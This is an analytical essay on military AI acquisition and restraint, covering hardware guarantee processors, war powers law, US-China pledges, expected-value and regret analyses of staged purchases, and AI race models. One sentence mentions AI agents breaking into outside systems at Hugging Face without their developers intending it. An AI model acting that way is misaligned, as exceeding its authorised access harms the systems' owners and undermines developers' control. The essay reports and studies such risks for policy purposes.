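Hardware-enabled guarantees would let a country prove some things about its AI without handing over the models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. It would monitor the chip and produce claims about the chip's past and future behaviour that other countries could verify. The device would sit in a secure enclosure and disable itself if someone tampered with it. A data centre might use these devices to prove that it had run only registered models, or that it had not trained a new model above an agreed size.

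The device helps only if the rival trusts it. China would have little reason to trust an American chip, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two produced different outputs.

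Someone would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a government slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 doctored devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Random tests therefore work better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a powerful model. A thief may need to compromise only one device to copy the model out of the protected system, and that device would have a one in a thousand chance of being tested. Other measures, such as cameras in the factories and a register of chips and data centres, would have to make up for this low chance of detection. Intelligence agencies would also look for stockpiles of ordinary chips.

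The technology isn't ready. Companies already sell some of the parts, such as security modules, but designed them for commercial customers, whose attackers are less determined than a national intelligence agency. The physical protection is the least mature part, because engineers can't check it with the mathematical methods they use for software and chip logic. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary technology might still take "several years" to develop.

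For military AI, the main limitation of a guarantee processor is that it can verify computations but not what people do with the results. It might prove that a ministry had run an approved model, but the model's answer could be a list of supply depots to protect or to bomb. The ministry would also have to let devices inside its classified data centres produce evidence for a rival, and a ministry that redacts its own oversight clauses would probably be reluctant to do so.

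Even well-tested inspection methods need an agreement that allows their use. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Approval rules and war powers

A government could also make it harder for its own officials to misuse a model. Patell and Guest suggest rules that require an audit whenever someone removes a model's safeguards, restrict access to the altered version, and require a public process for any change to the specification. These rules would create records and witnesses, making it a little harder for a leader to break the promise quietly. But a rival would notice that the executive can usually rewrite or waive its own rules, and that the Department has a Barrier Removal Board for this purpose.

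Patell and Guest also recommend appointing officials with a record of restraint, though officials leave and can change their minds. They also suggest preventing the Department from sharing information about secret AI-derived weapons with only a few members of Congress. They acknowledge that this might alarm a rival, which could take the new rule as a sign that such weapons were coming.

A law on war powers would be harder to undo. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have repeatedly used limited force without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally to stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have sometimes argued that the 60-day limit didn't apply, as with the 2011 air strikes in Libya. Patell and Guest propose a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before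 any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

Congress would have to draft such a law carefully. A 2014 bill applied only to combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A disarming cyber attack by AI systems might be over in hours and involve no troops. Covert action is another gap, because the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or delay it. Congress did not pass the 2014 bill or the two later ones that Patell and Guest cite.

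Of the practical proposals, a war powers law probably offers the most reassurance and requires the least new technology. It would give people outside the executive a chance to object before an attack, and a future president could not repeal it without Congress. However, a president might ignore the law in a crisis, and Congress might not punish a president whose strike succeeded.

### The pledges that governments have already made

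In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side offered a way to verify that it would keep this pledge, but the pledge is fairly believable because a leader has little to gain by handing that decision to a machine. If the gain from breaking the pledge is only 0.1, a penalty of 0.3 is more than enough to deter it. The gain is larger for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation. The pledge does not cover AI that advises the leader, and it places no limit on what a human may decide.

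The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding, and no body checks whether states comply. An early version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one did not. Under the declaration, states should give their military AI explicit and well-defined uses, which would reduce the uncertainty about later use if governments followed it. But the United States has adopted a policy of buying general-purpose models for any lawful purpose, which is hard to reconcile with that provision. It has faced no obvious penalty for doing so, which suggests that the declaration does little to constrain it.

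Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the convention's review conference ended on 21 November and gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

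So far, the conference has produced no promise about use that a state could keep or break. A binding protocol would give states more to lose, but like Directive 3000.09, it would probably do little about a chatbot that suggests targets to an officer.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after their summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government promised to limit any use of AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

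Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

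A state could fully comply with Bessent's version and still do most of what its rivals fear. The strike on the school in Minab probably complied with it, since by most accounts people made the final decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless states define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The incident channel may be more useful than the promise. It is a confidence-building measure, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as a way to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating. This is less of a problem for a channel. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded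 that it was under attack. AI agents have already broken into outside systems without their developers intending it, as they did at Hugging Face in July.

However, both governments would first need rules that make companies report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on which ones to share, as the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack as an accident, so the rival would want evidence such as logs. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, but neither government appears to have published any results.

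### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. A preventive war with a rival of similar strength would do the United States enormous harm even if it won, so it makes sense to give up the option of threatening the rival's survival if that makes war less likely. This is their reply to critics who could object that a country has no reason to reassure its adversaries and would throw away an advantage by promising not to use it. They add that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

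The reply is convincing for a government that does not want to dominate others, because such a government gives up something it never intended to use. The reply is weaker for an aggressive government. Suppose a government would gain 1.6 by exploiting its advantage and lose 0.5 if its rival attacked first. It is better off refusing any binding promise unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 76%, and few governments are likely to think the risk is that high. So the governments that most need restraining have the least reason to accept a large deposit.

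The scope of the promise is also a problem. Patell and Guest want to limit it to the survival of other countries, partly because they worry that adversaries could use such commitments to extract unreasonable ones. But a declining state fears for more than its survival. In the worked example, the buyer could use trade pressure and cyber attacks to cut the rival's share of influence without threatening its existence. A promise that also covered these tactics would reassure the rival more, but it would be a much larger concession.

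A mutual promise would be easier to defend at home because each side would get something in return for what it gave up. Both sides could agree, for example, not to use AI against each other's power grids and hospitals in peacetime. Patell and Guest focus on what the United States could do alone, but they suggest that countries acting together may have stronger measures. Each side could hold the other's deposit, and each would have a reason to allow inspections because it would want to inspect the other.

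## How is an acquisition analysed as a strategic bet?

Governments must decide whether to buy military AI systems without a believable promise about how future leaders and commanders will use them. Analysts can treat such a purchase as a strategic bet, a large, hard-to-reverse commitment that a buyer makes before it can know the consequences. They list the options, estimate how each would turn out if the systems were later used in different ways, and pick a rule for comparing the options.

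Analysing an acquisition as a strategic bet shows how likely harmful use would have to be before a cautious purchase becomes the better choice. In the example below, this threshold is about 8.6%. It depends on how much the government loses by moving slowly and on whether anyone other than the controller can stop a harmful use. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely harmful use is.

### What makes a purchase a bet

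A buyer has to commit to a military AI system before it knows the facts that matter most, which are who the commanders will be and which tasks they will give the system. By the time it finds out, it has paid for the system, connected its data and trained its staff.

An acquisition is also hard to reverse, as the slow removal of Claude showed. Maven replaced several older systems, so a commander who stopped trusting it could not simply return to them. If offices have copied a model's weights, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

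The result then depends on choices that people have not yet made. Unlike a roulette bet, a military purchase can change the odds, because it can lead a rival to buy a similar system or sabotage the one purchased.

Many purchases aren't bets in this sense. A ministry that rents a chatbot by the month to edit memos can cancel when something goes wrong. The same chatbot becomes a bet once officers build war plans around it.

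### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a general-purpose model. It could buy the model for any lawful use on all its networks. It could buy in stages, starting with a few tasks and adding others after an outside check, with an independent inspector who has the right to stop any use. Or it could hold off. "Harmful use" means acts such as secret surveillance of the whole population or an unprovoked attack on a neighbour. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

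| Option | If later use is restrained | If later use is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted acquisition | 10 | −40 |
| Staged acquisition with a right to stop | 7 | −8 |
| Holding off | −5 | −5 |

Staging brings less under restrained use because the checks take time and delay some useful tasks. Holding off leads to a loss of 5 in both columns because the armed forces fall behind their rivals, but it leaves the government without a system that anyone could misuse.

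The best-known way to choose is by expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of harmful use is 5%, unrestricted acquisition is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. Staging is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 8 = 6.25, and holding off is worth −5, so by this rule the government should buy without restrictions.

That choice is sensitive to the 5% chance of harmful use. If that chance is p, unrestricted acquisition is worth 10 − 50p and staging is worth 7 − 15p. Staging is better when p is above 3/35, or about 8.6%, and holding off is best only when p is above 80%.

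Expected value makes most sense for someone who places many small bets, such as an insurer, because good and bad results then average out. A government that bets once on something this important gets either 10 or −40, and it may not recover from the −40.

Under minimax regret, a government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, without using probabilities. Regret is the difference between the payoff the government gets and the best payoff it could have got if it had known how the system would be used. That best payoff is 10 under restrained use and −5 under harmful use.

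| Option | Regret if use is restrained | Regret if use is harmful | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted acquisition | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Staged acquisition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Holding off | 15 | 0 | 15 |

By this rule the government should buy in stages.

Maximin is a more pessimistic rule. The government compares only the worst result of each option, which is −40, −8 or −5, and holds off because that option's worst result, −5, is the least bad.

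The three rules therefore lead to three different decisions from the same table. Minimax regret and maximin don't require anyone to estimate the chance of harmful use, but a government following either rule would make the same choice even if that chance were one in a million. It would then give up a nearly certain gain to avoid a tiny risk. The choice under maximin also depends on holding off being safe. If weakness could invite an attack with a payoff of −30 for the government, that would be the worst result of holding off, and the rule would favour staging.

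### What it is worth to know more

If the government could learn how the system would be used, it would buy without restrictions if use would be restrained and hold off otherwise. At a 5% chance of harmful use, this would yield 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 on average. Without this knowledge it can get at most 7.5, so perfect knowledge would be worth 1.75. That value is only 0.7 at a 2% chance of harmful use, because the knowledge would rarely change the government's decision, and it rises to 3 once the chance passes 8.6%.

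Nobody can know for certain how a military AI system will be used, because its future controller may not have decided yet. A fallible check can still be worth paying for. Suppose an outside auditor watches a trial and gives a warning in 60% of the cases that would end in harmful use and in 10% of the cases that would not. If 50 of 1,000 such purchases would end in harmful use, the auditor would correctly warn about 30 of them and raise 95 false alarms.

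A warning would therefore be right only 24% of the time. That is far above 8.6%, so the government should buy in stages after a warning. Without a warning, the chance of harmful use drops to about 2.3%, and the government should buy without restrictions. This policy brings about 8.2 on average instead of 7.5, so the trial is worth up to 0.7. Although most of its warnings would be wrong, the trial would give the government over a third of the benefit of perfect knowledge.

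### The value of being able to stop

Option value is what a buyer gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. In the example, staging leaves the government 3 worse off when use is restrained, but the right to stop cuts its loss from 40 to 8 when use is harmful, a gain of 32. If the chance of harmful use is 5%, staging is not worthwhile, because the expected loss is 2.85 and the expected gain is 1.6. It is worthwhile at 10%, where the expected loss is 2.7 and the expected gain is 3.2.

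The whole benefit of staging comes from the right to stop. If that right works only half the time, the average loss under harmful use is 24, and staging becomes the better choice only when harmful use is more than about 16% likely. If it never works, staging only delays the loss from harmful use.

Much therefore depends on who holds the right. The Department can switch off its own systems, but that is no protection if the Department or the president wants the harmful use. A supplier that hosts a model could stop some uses, but Trump told agencies in his June memorandum not to depend on companies that can do this. Courts, inspectors and Congress remain, but they would first have to find out what was happening. Discovery took about three years in the case of Israel's stored phone calls, and a cyber attack could be over in hours.

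A ministry can also lose the option to stop without deciding to give it up. The staff who knew how to do the work by hand retire, the old software stops running, and after a few years the ministry still has the formal right to stop, but using it would shut down half a headquarters. A staged purchase keeps its value only if the ministry maintains some other way to do the job.

### Whose losses go into the table?

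Suppose people abroad would bear three-quarters of the harm in both kinds of purchase. If the government counts only its own citizens, the harm from harmful use is 10 instead of 40 after an unrestricted purchase, and 2 instead of 8 after a staged one. It would then buy without restrictions unless the chance of harmful use were above 27%. At a 10% chance, it should buy without restrictions, while a government that agrees on every fact but counts everyone should buy in stages.

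*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) describes this conflict using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who has it, like a president's duty to protect Americans. It is agent-neutral if it applies to everyone, like the reason to prevent suffering. Nagel thought both kinds are legitimate and that no reasoning can remove the tension between them.

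Cibralic argues that leaders should first exclude strategies with an unacceptable risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm to anyone, and then favour their own citizens when choosing among the rest, instead of averaging citizens' and foreigners' interests. If a government set the limit at a 1% chance of catastrophe and counted an outcome of −40 as catastrophic, it would have to reject unrestricted acquisition if the chance of harmful use were 5%, however large the gains. This protects foreigners better than a weighted average, but someone still has to choose the limit and estimate the risk.

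The controller's interests can also differ from the country's. A leader who wanted the system in order to stay in power might score "harmful use" at +20, and would then refuse restrictions however likely that use was. The people who fill in the table should therefore not all work for the controller.

### A model of racing

The table treats the cost of moving slowly as fixed, but it depends on what rivals do. The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They studied teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the same reasoning can apply to armed forces that could deploy a system sooner by skipping tests. It works as follows:

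- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works as planned with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
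- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They solve the model for three levels of knowledge. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

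| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake, and its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability has no close rival to react to. But this result doesn't support secrecy in general, because in the right-hand column, teams that know only their own capability can be in more danger than teams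 that know everyone's.

More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the table becomes 60%.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, precautions always slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions matter. Its most important omission for military acquisition is misuse. In the model, carelessness causes disasters, so a team that carefully builds a safe AI and then uses it to attack its neighbour counts as a success.

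Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a team with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is low (m = 1) and over 99% of the time when it is high (m = 10). They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions drastically if they learn they are close.

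They use the atomic bomb to illustrate how a government might act differently if it knew a rival was far behind. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points to another danger of secrecy. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, because his teams never try to hold each other to an agreement. Two states that want to slow down together each need to see whether the other is doing so. In practice they would see it late, because AI companies often have internal models more advanced than the ones they release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes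 this lag in its model.

### When is it rational to slow down?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises Armstrong's model for leaving out why states invest in the race. In its own model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and each country's payoff falls by c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half.

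A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating while the other does not. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so the extra chance of winning is worth 2.4. If the shared cost c is 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate alone, so they can stay at the normal pace. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, which is why Abraham and colleagues think it is so important to have ways to verify a rival's pace.

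The result can change with the choices available to each side. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar one-off game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option to strike first makes the situation less stable. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the risks the two countries share are large enough.

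Both models assume that the two governments see the risks the same way. If Washington put the shared loss at 3 and Beijing put it at 2, Beijing would accelerate, and Washington would then have reason to follow. A government that thinks the risk is high may therefore gain more by convincing its rival of this than by slowing down alone.

### What the January 2026 memorandum assumes

In the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what its developers or users intend. He also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

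The sentence is an instruction, and the unclassified memorandum gives no estimate of either risk. The comparison is also only between being slow and having a model that malfunctions, which leaves out a model that works perfectly for a controller with a bad purpose.

The memorandum could still be right if slowness does enough damage. If staging were worth only 4 to the government under restrained use, instead of 7, unrestricted acquisition would be the better bet up to a 16% chance of harmful use. If holding off meant a loss of 20 instead of 5, unrestricted acquisition would be better than holding off up to a 60% chance of harmful use. Almost any risk looks acceptable compared with a bad enough defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

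Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the value of speed itself. He argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow innovation, and the country ends up safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false. His best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead doesn't last.

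If rivals catch up that quickly, the extra speed of an unrestricted purchase may be worth only half as much as the table assumes, which would lower the purchase's value under restrained use from 10 to 8.5. Staging would then be the better bet at any chance of harmful use above 4.5%, including the original 5%. But a gap in test scores isn't the same as a gap in military strength, and an army that adopts a model a year earlier may keep an advantage in training and experience after its rival has an equally good model.

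Part of the memorandum does protect an option, the choice of which model to use. Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to drop a supplier or a faulty model, and the trouble with removing Claude shows why the Department might want that. But the order gives outsiders no way to stop a harmful use.

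### Sprints, marathons and preparing for the worst

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) divides American strategists by what they expect from AI. Sprinters think that human-level AI is close and that the first country to get it will keep its advantage, perhaps for good. They would put this race ahead of every other long-term defence investment, even if it meant scrapping a new fighter aircraft or submarine. Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another and think that wide adoption will matter more than having the best model. Sceptics fear a bubble and would spend on ships and missiles instead.

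Each bet carries a different risk. If the sprinters are wrong, the United States will have wasted hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industry, whereas if the sceptics are wrong, the United States may not be able to catch up. Webster recommends the marathon for now, mainly for its option value, since a government that follows it can speed up or slow down later.

The argument works only if the government notices in time that it has to change pace. Webster admits that AI progress is hard to observe and that people recognise it late. He also based his advice partly on a judgement in August 2025 that human-level AI was unlikely soon. OpenAI has since rated a model "Critical" for cyber capability, so a marathoner should at least have rechecked that judgement. The January memorandum doesn't fit neatly into his scheme, because it calls for a sprint towards wide adoption,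 which is the marathoners' goal.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions that must all be true for the sprinters' case to hold: that someone can build human-level AI soon, that controlling it would give a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that others are racing too. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. They also argue that a country can make the last assumption come true by racing.

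*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives advice that sounds like maximin but is closer to keeping options open. Chorev and Predd want the United States to become more competitive, and they don't tell it to hold off. They argue that leaders rarely choose their crises. American officials could see many of the trends that led to the attacks of September 2001 and the war in Ukraine, yet they had to rewrite their strategies afterwards. Chorev and Predd want governments to prepare for the hardest cases now, including with steps that seem unnecessary today. For a defence ministry, one such step would be a plan for removing a model quickly during a war.

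RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a strategy meant to avoid depending on a forecast. Rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it could survive however the technology develops and still have choices later.

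Good defences would reduce the losses in the example without requiring agreement on the probabilities. If holding off meant a loss of only 2 instead of 5, it would become better than staging at a 60% chance of harmful use instead of 80%. More importantly, a government that can survive being second has less reason to skip its tests. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a small advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one over time. But defences against a rival's AI don't protect citizens from their own government's use of AI.

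In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler goes further and argues that no state can be confident of winning, because it doesn't know what the next models will be able to do, what its rival has secretly built or stolen, or how either side's systems would perform in a real war. A Chinese hacking operation known as Volt Typhoon was inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023.

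Drexler thinks becoming confident could be even worse, because a rival that saw it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. He recommends small cooperative steps that he calls "zero-regret options", such as joint work on verification and defensive technology. He expects states to turn more fully to defence as AI improves.

Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the case for racing, because a sprinter could accept a 10% chance of winning if the prize were large enough and trying didn't make losing worse. Drexler's stronger argument is that trying can make losing worse, by frightening a rival into an attack. Calling inspections and defensive tools "zero-regret" also seems too optimistic, since inspections can reveal secrets and a defensive tool can show an attacker what to work around. But any regret is probably small compared with the −40 of a purchase that goes badly wrong,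 which is a good enough reason to choose these measures.

### What the calculation can't settle

Above all, nobody can defend a precise probability of harmful use. The public record doesn't contain a rate of misuse, and a rate for past systems might not apply to a more capable model under a different leader. Yet a small change in the estimate reverses the decision, since expected value favours unrestricted acquisition at 5% and staged acquisition at 10%. An office that wants to buy the system and the critics who oppose it will each find reasons for the estimate that supports their position.

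The payoffs are no more reliable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of the results in their table, not the numbers. Of the three rules here, only maximin works with the order alone. The 8.6% threshold depends entirely on the sizes of the invented payoffs, so applying it to a real purchase would be a mistake.

The example also uses the same chance of harmful use for every option. Broad access probably raises that chance, because more people can try more things and fewer people check. If staging kept the chance at 5%, unrestricted acquisition would be the worse bet once its chance exceeded 7.5%. The purchase can also change what rivals do. If it led a rival to launch a preventive attack, that would add a loss that the table leaves out.

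Looking at one purchase at a time can hide the total risk, because each could look like a good bet to the office that approved it. If a government made 20 such purchases, each with an independent 5% chance of harmful use, the chance of harmful use in at least one case would be about 64%.

A range of probabilities reflects the uncertainty more honestly than a single estimate. Suppose experts can agree only that the chance of harmful use is between 1% and 20%. Unrestricted acquisition is then worth 9.5 at the lowest estimate and 0 at the highest, while staged acquisition is worth 6.85 and 4. Buying in stages is therefore worth 2.65 less if the lowest estimate is right and 4 more if the highest one is. With these payoffs, officials who want an unrestricted purchase would have to show that the chance of harmful use is below 8.6%, which would require evidence about later use that no ministry has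 published.
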